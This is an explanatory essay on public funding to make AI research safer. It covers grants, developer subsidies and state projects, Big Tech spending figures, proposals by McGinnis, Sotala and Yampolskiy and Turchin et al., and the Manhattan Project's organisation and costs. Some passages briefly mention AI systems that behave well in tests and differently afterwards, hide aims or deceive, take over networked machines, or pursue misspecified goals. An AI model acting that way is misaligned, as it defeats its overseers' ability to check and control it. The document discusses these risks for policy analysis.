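# Government funding to steer AI research toward safety, and the Manhattan Project as a precedent

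## What does it mean to steer AI research with public money?

Steering AI research with public money means spending government funds so that the most capable AI systems are safe when they arrive. Governments have long paid for research that companies would not fund, and have occasionally taken on a technical goal themselves, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. AI differs from a subsidised technology such as batteries, where it matters rather little which firm succeeds first. The worry is that the first developer to build a sufficiently capable AI system may gain an advantage that nobody can later undo, or may build something it cannot control. If so, a subsidy fails if its results come after that system is built.

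### AGI, alignment and two kinds of research

These proposals are mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary slightly. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how anyone could tell that AGI had come within reach of a crash programme, meaning a large, urgent, publicly funded effort toward one technical goal. Their definition is stricter, requiring AGI to reach human level in every cognitive domain. They add that such a machine would exceed human level in many areas at once, because it would keep the speed and memory that computers already have. For example, a program that understood English as well as a secondary-school pupil could also memorise all of Wikipedia. Some researchers expect that AGI could then improve its own design, and Levin and Maas think the prospect could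 tempt states into a race, since the first to have AGI might come to dominate the rest.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives a similar definition that also rules out harmful side effects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends the word to an AI system's goals and values, though it acknowledges that current work mostly concerns behaviour. An aligned system can still do damage if the people directing it want that.

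These differences in definition affect what a government gets for its money. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies one usage in which a system counts as aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Aligning a system in this sense means making it better at tasks, which companies already have strong commercial reasons to do. Government funding for this work would therefore lead to crowding out, where public money replaces private spending that would have happened anyway. The case for public money is stronger where customers would not notice a fault, for example because people cannot easily check the system's work or because it behaves well in tests and differently afterwards.

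Safety research is the wider term, covering work that aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, including alignment, testing and security. For example, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that a person can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible on its own initiative, which should leave less room for deception or hidden aims. The project appears in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, announces the first grants from the Alignment Project, a fund it leads.

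Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. The simplest case is scaling, in which researchers train a language model with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more text and more computing power, then see what it can do that its predecessor could not. Levin and Maas use the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI text-generating model that surprised researchers in 2020, and cite an estimate that the computing for its training cost $12 million.

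Safety research and capability research overlap. Another of the British grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training toward safer outcomes. The project will also test whether a change to the model's internal design speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, one grant will have paid for both a safety advance and a capability advance. That would not be a misuse of the money, but a government that hoped to speed up safety *relative to* capability would have to count the result as progress in both.

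### Three things a government might fund

A government that wants safer AI can fund shared research, particular developers, or a project of its own. People call all three "funding safety," and it is easy to defend one with an argument that supports only another.

Shared research means safety research that any developer can use, such as a published method, a test or a piece of software. The government does not have to predict which company will reach AGI first, because whichever company does can use the method. Economists use the word spillover for a benefit of research that reaches people who did not pay for it, including rivals. Spillovers are ordinarily a reason for firms to spend too little on research, but here they are the purpose of the spending. To succeed, a method has to be ready in time and work on the most capable systems, not only on the small ones that a university can afford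 to train. The frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train the most capable systems of their day, also have to adopt it, which will depend heavily on how much time, money or performance they must give up to do so. Even an excellent method could have no effect if it doubles the cost of training, because a developer in a hurry will not use it.

The government can instead back particular developers, paying those it judges safer than their rivals to go faster, or to stay in the race at all. This works only if the money puts a careful developer in front or lengthens its lead, which is the time it has for safety work before its nearest rival catches up. If a careful developer receives a billion dollars and still comes second, the funding has failed. The government also has to judge correctly which developers are safer, probably relying in large part on what the companies disclose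 about themselves. And the developer has to remain careful once it is ahead, using its lead for safety work rather than to start on the next, more capable model.

A grant can achieve one of these aims and fail at the other. Suppose a government gives a careful company $100 million to develop a better way of inspecting models, the company publishes the method, and a less careful rival copies it and finishes its system first. The grant worked as shared research, because the rival's system is safer than it would otherwise have been. But it failed as a bet on the careful company, and may even have put that company further behind, since its staff spent time developing a method that the rival could simply copy.

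The remaining option is a state project, in which a government owns or directs AI development rather than only subsidising it. The government no longer has to guess whether a company's concern for safety is sincere, because it gives the orders. But it also has to assemble the people and machines, finish ahead of private and foreign rivals, make the system safe, and then use it well. The project would fail if it finished first with an unsafe system, or if it built a safe system after someone else had already built an unsafe one.

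The Manhattan Project is the usual model for this, but the comparison needs some care. Levin and Maas point out that an AGI effort on that scale would not have to isolate scientists at a remote site. A government could secretly support private companies, and the work could be spread across many places because computing needs less concentrated facilities than experimental physics. They regard massive funding and strategic urgency as the essential similarity. These features describe a crash programme, which need not be a state project. A government could fund companies heavily and urgently yet own nothing at the end, or it could own a modest laboratory that is in no hurry. The size of the budget is therefore a poor guide to how much control the public would have over the result, and that control matters a great deal to anyone who wants the money to improve safety.

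### How governments pay

How a government funds research is partly a separate choice from what research it funds. A grant pays researchers to pursue a question, and they normally keep the money even if the answer disappoints. The Alignment Project's grants in 2025 ran from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Under a contract, the government specifies the work and pays for its delivery. This gives it more control than a grant does, but it has to know beforehand what it wants. A prize goes to whoever meets a stated goal. The government pays only for success, and entrants have to finance their own attempts, which favours those who already have money.

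In an advance purchase, the government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, provided it meets a standard. For AI, the standard could be a safety test, which would give every developer who wanted the sale a reason to pass it. Free computing time gives researchers the use of processors they could not otherwise afford. The Alignment Project offers it alongside its grants, as credits for cloud computing and for access to existing models, and says this allows experiments "beyond typical academic reach". The government can also employ researchers directly in a state laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute works partly in this way, with more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models.

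Most of these forms of funding can serve more than one target. Computing time, for example, could go to academics who publish everything or to a single favoured company. Contracts have the widest range of uses. A small contract buys a specific test or tool, while a very large one turns a subsidised developer into something close to a state project, whatever its legal form, if officials set the company's research agenda and decide who may use the results.

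### The private money that public money meets

Any public programme now enters a field in which companies spend more than most governments spend on any single purpose. This spending is usually measured by the capital expenditure of four American firms: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets, here mostly data centres, their chips and the surrounding equipment. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put the four companies' combined forecast for the year at about $650 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the companies then raised their forecasts, which totalled $720–740 billion after the third-quarter results.

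| Planned capital spending for 2026, in billions of dollars | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| All four | about 650 (Bloomberg Government, February) | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for a possible total of $828 billion. For comparison, he puts American defence spending this fiscal year at roughly $1 trillion.

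The total is best taken as a measure of how much hardware the industry can draw on, not as the budget for frontier AI research, which uses an unknown part of that hardware. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies for AI and for ordinary purposes, and the rest went elsewhere in the firm. About 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the same quarter was for data centres, some of which will stand for decades. Meta told investors that its AI model Muse takes a great deal of computing to run, and running a model for customers is not research on the next one. The plans do not show how much of the money will go into training new systems. They also leave out researchers' salaries and whatever OpenAI and Anthropic spend themselves.

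Even after a heavy discount, the companies' spending is far larger than public funding for safety. The Alignment Project had a little over £27 million for some 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and more from Microsoft and others. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in a single recent quarter, or about $2.5 billion a day. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the whole British fund in roughly twenty minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because a mathematician's time costs much less than a data centre and a good theoretical idea may be worth more than its cost suggests. It is fairer for safety research that needs experiments on very large models.

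Given the same figures, a government can no longer assume, as it reasonably could a few years ago, that a budget on the Manhattan Project's scale would put it far ahead of everyone else. In 2020, Levin and Maas calculated that the project's peak share of national output, about 0.4%, would be roughly $80 billion a year for the United States. They judged an AGI effort of that size to be effectively beyond private means, and observed that no AI laboratory had yet secured even a few billion dollars a year. Amazon's capital plan for 2026 alone is more than two and a half times that $80 billion. The comparison is inexact, because the American economy has grown since 2020, so 0.4% would be worth more today, and Amazon is not running one concentrated project to build AGI.

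Computing capacity is also in short supply. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. A state that wanted a great many processors quickly would have to wait its turn with other buyers or use its powers to get priority.

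Private spending at the time a public programme starts is hard to predict. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. But in a November Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months. If private investment fell sharply, each public dollar would have more influence in the race, and careful developers might need a new backer.

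## Who proposed that governments fund the safest AI builders, and why?

In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, proposed that the US government fund AI that would not endanger people. He called this "friendly AI", a term he took from the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He defined it as a machine with human-like abilities that will not decide by itself to harm humans, and he did not specify how to build one. He wrote in the abstract that government support would make friendly AI more likely to "emerge before other more dangerous kinds". He was answering both people who wanted to stop AI research and people who wanted the government to leave it alone.

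### Banning the research or leaving it alone

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known call to stop. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Joy accepted that AI might bring great benefits, but thought the danger of losing control of it was greater. The history of the atomic scientists had convinced him that such work can become hard to stop. He therefore called for "relinquishment", abandoning the technologies that could lead to human-level AI, and suggested that scientists take an oath, similar to the Hippocratic oath, not to work on them.

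McGinnis thought relinquishing AI was impossible. He first considered one country giving it up alone. AI was already helping armies. American forces had 10 Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 by the end of 2007. If the United States gave up AI, hostile states would have more reason to develop it, because it would give them an advantage over the world's strongest military power.

He compared the alternative, a treaty, with efforts to control nuclear weapons. Governments had failed to talk Iran and North Korea out of their nuclear programmes, even though a bomb requires a large industrial plant and involves relatively few technologies. There are many possible routes to human-level AI, some still undiscovered, and the research needed very little equipment. "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage," he wrote, and the institutions doing it were no richer than colleges. Inspectors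 would not know where to look, and for the same reason he doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

The oath also drew objections. Many scientists would refuse it because they did not share Joy's fears, governments would not let their scientists keep it, and private industry would pay people to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to comply could not easily tell which discoveries would eventually advance AI. This last point is also a problem for McGinnis, whose own proposal relies on experts to predict which research will lead to friendly AI. That is presumably hard too if nobody can predict which research will lead to dangerous AI.

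The Singularity Institute agreed that relinquishment was infeasible, but it also opposed regulation. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked this position in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), which quoted the institute's prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". The institute also thought regulations unnecessary, because it expected the most advanced projects to tend toward friendliness without them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the guidelines, then challenged supporters of regulation to name a single rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds, and said that nobody had yet done so. Hibbard replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and that he did not claim to know exactly how to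 regulate.

McGinnis's proposal offers a way out of this dispute, because a government that cannot write good rules may still be able to provide funding. He shared the institute's distrust of regulation, but he read the institute as wanting the government to stay out entirely. That reading may be slightly unfair. The institute's list of policies put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign beside "selective support", though such support could come from private donors.

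### McGinnis's programme

Funding friendly AI makes sense only if someone can build it. McGinnis thought that people who doubted it could be built were treating machines too much like humans. Humans put themselves and their relatives first because animals that did so left more descendants. AI does not have that history, so it need not want power. He allowed that it might if developers bred AI systems by having them compete against one another, or if the desire emerged unexpectedly from some line of research. But he thought the main danger was indifference, where a machine solves a problem in a way that happens to hurt people. He considered indifference much easier to cure than malevolence because developers could program a machine to weigh human values, which public money would give them a reason to do.

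He modelled the funding on the National Institutes of Health, the US agency that funds medical research, where panels of scientists read applications and choose among them. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects designed both to advance AI and to include suitable safeguards. He chose this model because the government did not know enough to write a list of requirements for a friendly AI project. It also had no clear definition of the finished product, which made a prize less suitable because it would be hard to tell whether an entrant had won. The programme would be "quite modest and inexpensive" at first, and the government could expand it once it had shown results.

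McGinnis's proposal required researchers to advance AI as well as make it safer. He wanted faster progress because he expected AI to help governments foresee the effects of other new technologies, such as nanotechnology and biotechnology. A researcher who could make existing systems safer, but not more capable, would not fit his programme well. The programme is therefore closer to backing particular developers than to funding shared research. McGinnis says this most plainly in a footnote, where he writes that government support would give friendly AI "the momentum to triumph over potentially less friendly versions". He added that if friendly AI kept a head start in computing power, people could use it to find defences against other, more dangerous AI.

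McGinnis would start with a modest grant programme and expand it after it had succeeded, but it is unclear how anyone would know that it had. He rejected a prize partly because nobody could define friendly AI clearly enough, and the same problem makes it hard to judge whether the grants are working. He could reply that experts often recognise progress they could not have specified beforehand. That is true in medicine, but medical reviewers can eventually see whether patients recover. Reviewers of AI grants have no comparable way to check whether a system will stay friendly when it becomes much more powerful than anything yet built.

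He was probably also too optimistic about indifference. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposed solutions, argues that a powerful AGI could threaten human survival through indifference alone, and that nobody has found a way to state human values precisely enough for a machine. For example, a machine told to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible might alter their brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to provide. Developers now train their systems instead of writing the behaviour in by hand, which changes the difficulty somewhat, but they still cannot be sure what goals a system has learned. If suitable safeguards do not exist yet, a panel would have to pay people to invent some before it could choose projects that have them.

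### Other tests for funding

McGinnis's proposal drew little attention. Sotala and Yampolskiy give it two sentences under the heading "Regulate research", although McGinnis offered it as an alternative to regulation. Alongside it they describe a plan from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Legg wanted an organisation to make AGI as safe as possible by funding teams the way venture capitalists fund start-ups, backing promising ones and dropping any that failed to make significant progress. Such a fund would have to be careful about what it counted as progress, because capability is much easier to demonstrate than safety, and a team that feared losing its money would be tempted to demonstrate capability.

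Yampolskiy and a co-author had proposed that universities set up review boards for AGI research, like those that oversee medical experiments on people. A board could supervise a risky project, limit its funding or ban it, while encouraging work on safety. Whereas McGinnis wanted governments to fund the safest builders, these boards would withhold money from dangerous work.

None of these proposals bases funding on the researchers' ethics. McGinnis's panels would judge a project's design, Legg would base funding on a team's progress, and the review boards would judge how dangerous the research was. Joy's oath comes closest to an ethical test, but it had no money attached. There is good reason to prefer the other tests. Sotala and Yampolskiy are mainly concerned with AGI that does harm even though its owners meant well, and all of those owners would pass a test of good intentions.

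The review boards and the grants share an idea that Sotala and Yampolskiy, following earlier writers, call differential intellectual progress. It means prioritizing research that reduces risk over research that increases it, so that people learn how to make superhuman AI safe before they learn how to build it. McGinnis's grants might not meet this standard, because every project they funded would also advance AI capabilities.

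Sorting research into the two kinds is also difficult. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of better communication networks, which could make AGI more dangerous by connecting more machines for it to take over, or less dangerous by making the networks harder to attack. Work on AGI itself is hard to classify too, because some researchers want to wait until they know which designs are safe, while others would rather start early, when primitive hardware will keep progress slow and gradual. A funding agency would have to take a side in that dispute, even if unintentionally.

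### When only some AI is safe

A more serious objection applies even if the grants work perfectly. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that making only some AGIs safe is not enough to avoid a catastrophe. A proposal must ensure that nearly all AGIs are safe, or that the unsafe ones cannot do much harm. If a government funds five careful laboratories and all five build safe systems, but a sixth, unfunded laboratory builds an unsafe one a year later, the public may be no better off.

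McGinnis would answer that the friendly systems would have a head start, so by then they would be more powerful and people could use them for defence. This might work, but only if the friendly systems stay ahead permanently and defending against a dangerous AI is not much harder than building one. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not rely on a head start. They list many obstacles to regulation but generally favour it, because they regard an arms race over AGI as one of the worst possible outcomes. They admit they do not know which form of regulation would work best. Sotala wrote this while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had once dismissed regulation as unworkable.

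### Gathering the best researchers in one project

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) starts from the objection about unsafe rivals. It distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI system safe, from global solutions, which deal with every AI system on Earth. McGinnis's grants are a local solution. A local solution can become global if the first powerful AI is safe and all others are then prevented or limited. Because it would then matter greatly who builds the first one, the paper considers gathering the best researchers to build it in something like the Manhattan Project.

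Turchin and colleagues suggest that, with enough of the best minds in one place, the project could build a self-improving AI and solve the safety problem at the same time. It would also put the knowledge of how to build such an AI and how to make it safe in one organisation. Otherwise, one group might know how to make AI safe while another group without that knowledge built it first.

They also expect that, if AI follows the pattern of nuclear weapons, such a project will be more careful than its successors. Manhattan Project scientists studied whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Later nuclear programmes, according to Turchin and colleagues, were less concerned with safety. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian workers dropped explosives meant for their country's first bomb while assembling it, though the explosives did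 not go off.

Finally, concentrating research in one institution could make it faster than the rest of the world and give it what they call a "safety time gap". A project three years ahead of its nearest rival could spend two of them testing its system and still finish first. In an undated earlier version, *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that Google might already be one or two years ahead of its competitors, but the published paper omits that guess.

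The evidence about care is the weakest part of the case. It consists of three anecdotes, and the Soviet one is about how an army used a finished weapon, which is weak evidence of how carefully scientists designed it. The American study of the atmosphere also has another possible explanation. Nobody had ever set off a nuclear explosion, whereas later countries could see that the atmosphere had survived. The Americans may have been careful because they were first, rather than because their government had gathered them in one project. If so, whoever comes first in AI might be equally careful without state help. The argument about the lead is much stronger because it does not depend on the scientists having unusually good character, but it does require the project to use its lead to improve safety.

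Turchin and colleagues themselves doubt that the team with the best theory of AI safety will also build the first AI, unless that team belongs to an international collaboration. They therefore want safety researchers to persuade other teams to use their methods, or even to sell the methods as a product. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which planned in the 2000s to build the first friendly AI itself, had already turned to producing safety research for others to use. Turchin and colleagues also warn that an AI designed to stop foreign rivals could start a war.

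Turchin and colleagues set out the argument for a Manhattan Project but do not recommend one. They name five approaches that they think could most safely work on a global scale, including AI safety as a commercial service, but a single concentrated project is not among them.

### Money, motives and the number of teams

In the same paper, Turchin and colleagues say less about ordinary funding. They list the total amount of money available among the things that could make a race safer, but do not say whether a government should increase or reduce it. They think a race with many participants is too complicated for anyone to be sure how it would respond. They mention prizes only in a list of things that affect the race, without arguing for or against them.

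They are more specific about motives, citing the risk researcher Seth Baum, who warned that paying people to do something can weaken their own desire to do it, so that they stop when the money runs out. This is a problem for McGinnis, because a laboratory that adds safeguards to win a grant might remove them when the grant ends, which could be just as its systems are becoming dangerous. But funding can also have a useful side effect, whatever people's motives are. If talented people take jobs in safety research, fewer are left to work on capability, and capability research slows down.

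Turchin and colleagues also report a finding by Nick Bostrom and others that the overall risk is lower when fewer teams are competing. They put the number of AI teams at very roughly a hundred, with most of the research coming from about ten large companies. The finding seems to favour one big project over McGinnis's panels, since grants to many small laboratories could add new competitors. But a state project reduces the number of teams only if it absorbs existing ones, and a new government laboratory that leaves the companies alone would add one more.

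### What changes when AI no longer fits in a garage

McGinnis's claim about the garage no longer holds for the most advanced AI. A student can still do useful research on a small model, but training a frontier system takes a huge number of specialised chips and the data centres to hold them. This removes part of his case against regulation, because inspectors who could never search every garage might be able to keep track of very large data centres. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already noted in 2015 that advanced research tends to need major investments, which a government might detect. Turchin and colleagues later counted about 200 chip factories in the world, each costing billions of dollars, and put the number of large data centres and similar facilities in the thousands.

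It does not remove the whole case. States still want military advantage from AI, perhaps more than they did in 2010, and being able to verify a treaty does not make them want to sign it. Building AGI in a garage could also become plausible again. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise the possibility of a breakthrough that lets AGI run on far less hardware, and they point out that even an AGI that was expensive to develop would be cheap to copy. Inspectors who can detect a very large training run may have no way to find a stolen copy of the finished system.

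High computing costs make it far more expensive for McGinnis's programme to put a friendly project in the lead, but easier to keep it there, because they keep most rivals out. If anyone could build powerful AI in a garage, a rival with a better idea might overtake the project at almost no expense. The British Alignment Project is close to the modest first stage that McGinnis had in mind. It can pay for good ideas about safety and may turn out to be excellent value, but its fund is tiny beside what the largest companies spend, so it cannot give any developer the momentum to win.

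A government that wanted to put the safest builder in the lead would now have to spend roughly as much as those companies do, or fund a company that already has the hardware. The second option is cheaper but gives the government little influence, because a company with a $200 billion budget can easily turn down a $100 million grant if the safeguards that come with it would delay its next model.

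## How did the Manhattan Project reach its goal in three years?

McGinnis wanted the government to start with modest grants and spend more once they had produced results. American research on the atomic bomb began in much the same way. The government started paying for research on nuclear fission in 1940, and the later crash programme relied on what those early grants had established. People who say the Manhattan Project took three years are counting from 1942, when President Franklin Roosevelt approved the development of a bomb, to July 1945, when the first one exploded in the New Mexico desert.

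### The small grants of 1939 to 1941

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Physicists worked out that the fragments weighed slightly less than the original nucleus because some of its mass had become energy. Each split also releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, which the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted, warning that a chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany might be pursuing them. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, whose first grant was $6,000 for experiments at Columbia University.

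The work grew slowly from there, as Gross and Sampat (2022) recount in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*. In June 1940 the uranium committee became part of the National Defense Research Committee, a new body in which civilian scientists directed weapons research. The engineer Vannevar Bush chaired the new body, and a year later he took charge of its larger successor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Bush's colleagues disagreed about whether fission had any military use, so they asked a group of physicists from outside the field to review it. The reviewers recommended a "strongly intensified effort" but thought useful results were probably years away. The uranium committee asked for three times as much money and placed more than a dozen new contracts, but the total was still only a few hundred thousand dollars.

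British scientists were more confident. In July 1941 their government's MAUD Committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. American physicists close to the work were reaching a similar view, and in October Bush took the question to Roosevelt. He explained that the prediction rested only on laboratory data, and that nobody knew whether a full-scale attempt to separate uranium would succeed. Roosevelt told him to proceed. In December, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt urged him to press on with the physics and plan the engineering at the same time.

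The government spent so little in these years that they don't show what public money achieves without urgency. Bush's first condition for any project was that it should help win the war, and until 1941 he had little reason to think a bomb would be ready in time. With a larger budget in 1940, scientists might have made the measurements that settled the question earlier, perhaps by several months. But it would not have made sense to build a factory, because nobody knew what it should contain.

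Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had spent even 40% of its national output on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a working bomb by 1935. Scientists could not yet break the task into smaller problems, such as separating isotopes or shaping the explosives, and give each to a team of engineers, as they could by 1942. This is a thought experiment, but it is hard to dispute, since nobody had discovered fission in 1932.

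### Several routes to one explosive

Natural uranium cannot be made into a bomb because less than 1% of it is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a factory has to separate them by their slight difference in weight.

The American scientists had three ways to separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. In the electromagnetic method, magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve into a separate collector. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules drift outward.

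The scientists could also avoid the separation problem by building a nuclear reactor, in which uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and eventually becomes plutonium. Plutonium also works in a bomb, and chemists can extract it because it is a different element from uranium. This kind of reactor needs a substance to slow the neutrons down, and the scientists considered graphite and heavy water.

By May 1942 none of these five methods had pulled ahead. The scientists leading the work proposed to start building pilot plants for all five before anyone had shown that any would work on a large scale. Bush sent the plan to Roosevelt and suggested that the Army do the building. Some of the money would be wasted, but military leaders believed that Germany was probably working on a bomb too, and that even a short delay could be catastrophic.

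On 2 December 1942 a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. It was a scientific success, but Gross and Sampat note that the experimental reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. The main difficulty was now scale, which the Army was better placed to handle than a research agency.

The Army's Corps of Engineers had set up the Manhattan Engineer District that summer and in September had put Leslie Groves, an officer with long experience of large construction projects, in charge. OSRD handed over its fission contracts on 1 May 1943. By then its scientists had given up on the centrifuge, and they dropped heavy water soon afterwards. Groves turned the research groups into an engineering and production effort and brought in industrial companies to run the sites. DuPont, the chemical company, built and operated the plutonium reactors at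 Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The uranium plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the laboratory that designed the bombs was at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

The project never settled on a single method, and in 1944 Groves added another, thermal diffusion, which the Navy had been developing. It works because the lighter form of uranium tends to collect near a hot surface. The plant could enrich uranium only slightly, but engineers fed its output into the other plants, so methods that had begun as rivals became successive stages of one process. Hanford supplied the plutonium for the bomb exploded in the Trinity test in July 1945. The project had funded several routes in case some failed, and it ended up producing two kinds of bomb within weeks of each other.

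Groves could also claim the highest wartime priority for scarce materials. Copper was so short that the project borrowed more than 13,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the electromagnets at Oak Ridge. Groves kept the work secret by telling most employees only what they needed for their own jobs, which protected the project from spies but made it harder for one group to learn from another. OSRD had also restricted information between its divisions to maintain secrecy.

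The secrecy extended to Congress, which approved the budget. The Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions or visiting the sites, according to Stine (2009) in a study for the US Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project what amounted to a blank cheque, although they knew almost nothing about it.

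### Where the money went

The project needed open-ended funding. Stine puts its cost at $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The first estimate, which covered only 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million. Even allowing for the shorter period, the planners underestimated the cost by a factor of roughly ten or more. The project might not have survived if it had been required to justify every overrun in public.

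Very little of the money paid for scientific research in the usual sense. OSRD's fission contracts, more than 100 with nearly 50 contractors, totaled $19 million, less than 1% of what the Army's project later cost. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's spending went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only about 4% to Los Alamos. When the workforce peaked at about 125,000 people in mid-1944, most of them were construction workers.

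Stine compares the project with the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the moon, and with the US government's research on energy technology after the 1973 oil embargo. She measures the energy research both over its whole life and during its best-funded years.

| Programme | Total cost (billions of 2008 dollars) | Average per year (billions of 2008 dollars) | Share of federal spending in peak year | Share of GDP in peak year |
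|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | 22 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | 98 | 7 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1975–80 | 40 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | 118 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo took the same share of the economy at their peaks, but Apollo took more than twice the share of the federal budget. This is because the government was spending so much on everything else during the war that the bomb project was a small part of the budget and much easier to hide.

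Later spending on energy research suggests that the size of the Manhattan Project's budget does not by itself explain its success. In the late 1970s, after adjusting for inflation, the US government spent as much per year on energy research as it had on Apollo, and considerably more than it had on the Manhattan Project. Observers have generally judged the energy research less successful.

### Why it worked

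Stine suggests several reasons for the difference. The Manhattan Project had one goal, and everyone involved could tell whether they had reached it. Energy research was supposed to diversify the country's supplies, produce something companies could sell and protect the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. For example, a 2009 bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence listed seven goals, including cheaper alternative vehicles, a working fusion reactor and a way to make radioactive waste harmless for 5,000 years. The House of Representatives voted down an amendment containing the bill by 256 votes to 172.

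The energy programmes also responded to a different kind of threat. The energy crisis was mostly an economic problem, though President Jimmy Carter called it the "moral equivalent of war", and it became less pressing when oil prices fell. Funding for most of the programmes dropped steadily during the 1980s. The government was also the only customer for the bomb and did not much care about the price, whereas a new energy technology has to be good enough for private buyers to choose it over what they already have.

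These explanations are sensible, but the three programmes differ in almost every respect, so we cannot tell from comparing them which difference mattered most. Cheap clean energy may be a harder technical problem than the bomb was in 1942. It is also hard to separate the effect of a clear goal from the effect of the state of the science. Roosevelt could order a bomb because physicists had already shown him roughly what one would involve.

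Gross and Sampat give more of the credit to how OSRD organised research. Before the war the federal government had paid for very little outside research except in agriculture, so Bush's staff had to invent most of the procedures, which they designed for speed. They could review a proposal within a week and send a letter that let work start before a contract was signed. Contracts described the problem in general terms and left the method to the researcher. They typically ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that good work would get an extension. When choosing laboratories, OSRD preferred those that needed the fewest new staff and least new equipment, and it gave little weight to cost or to spreading the money fairly.

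Patents were harder to settle because the first contracts gave the government sole power to decide who would own an invention, and several companies refused to sign. They did not want to lend their best people to a government that might license the results to competitors. OSRD gave in to most of them, letting them apply for the patents while the government kept a free licence for military use. It applied these terms to fission at first, then took back the power to decide ownership once a bomb looked likely. A government paying AI companies for research would face a similar negotiation from a weaker position.

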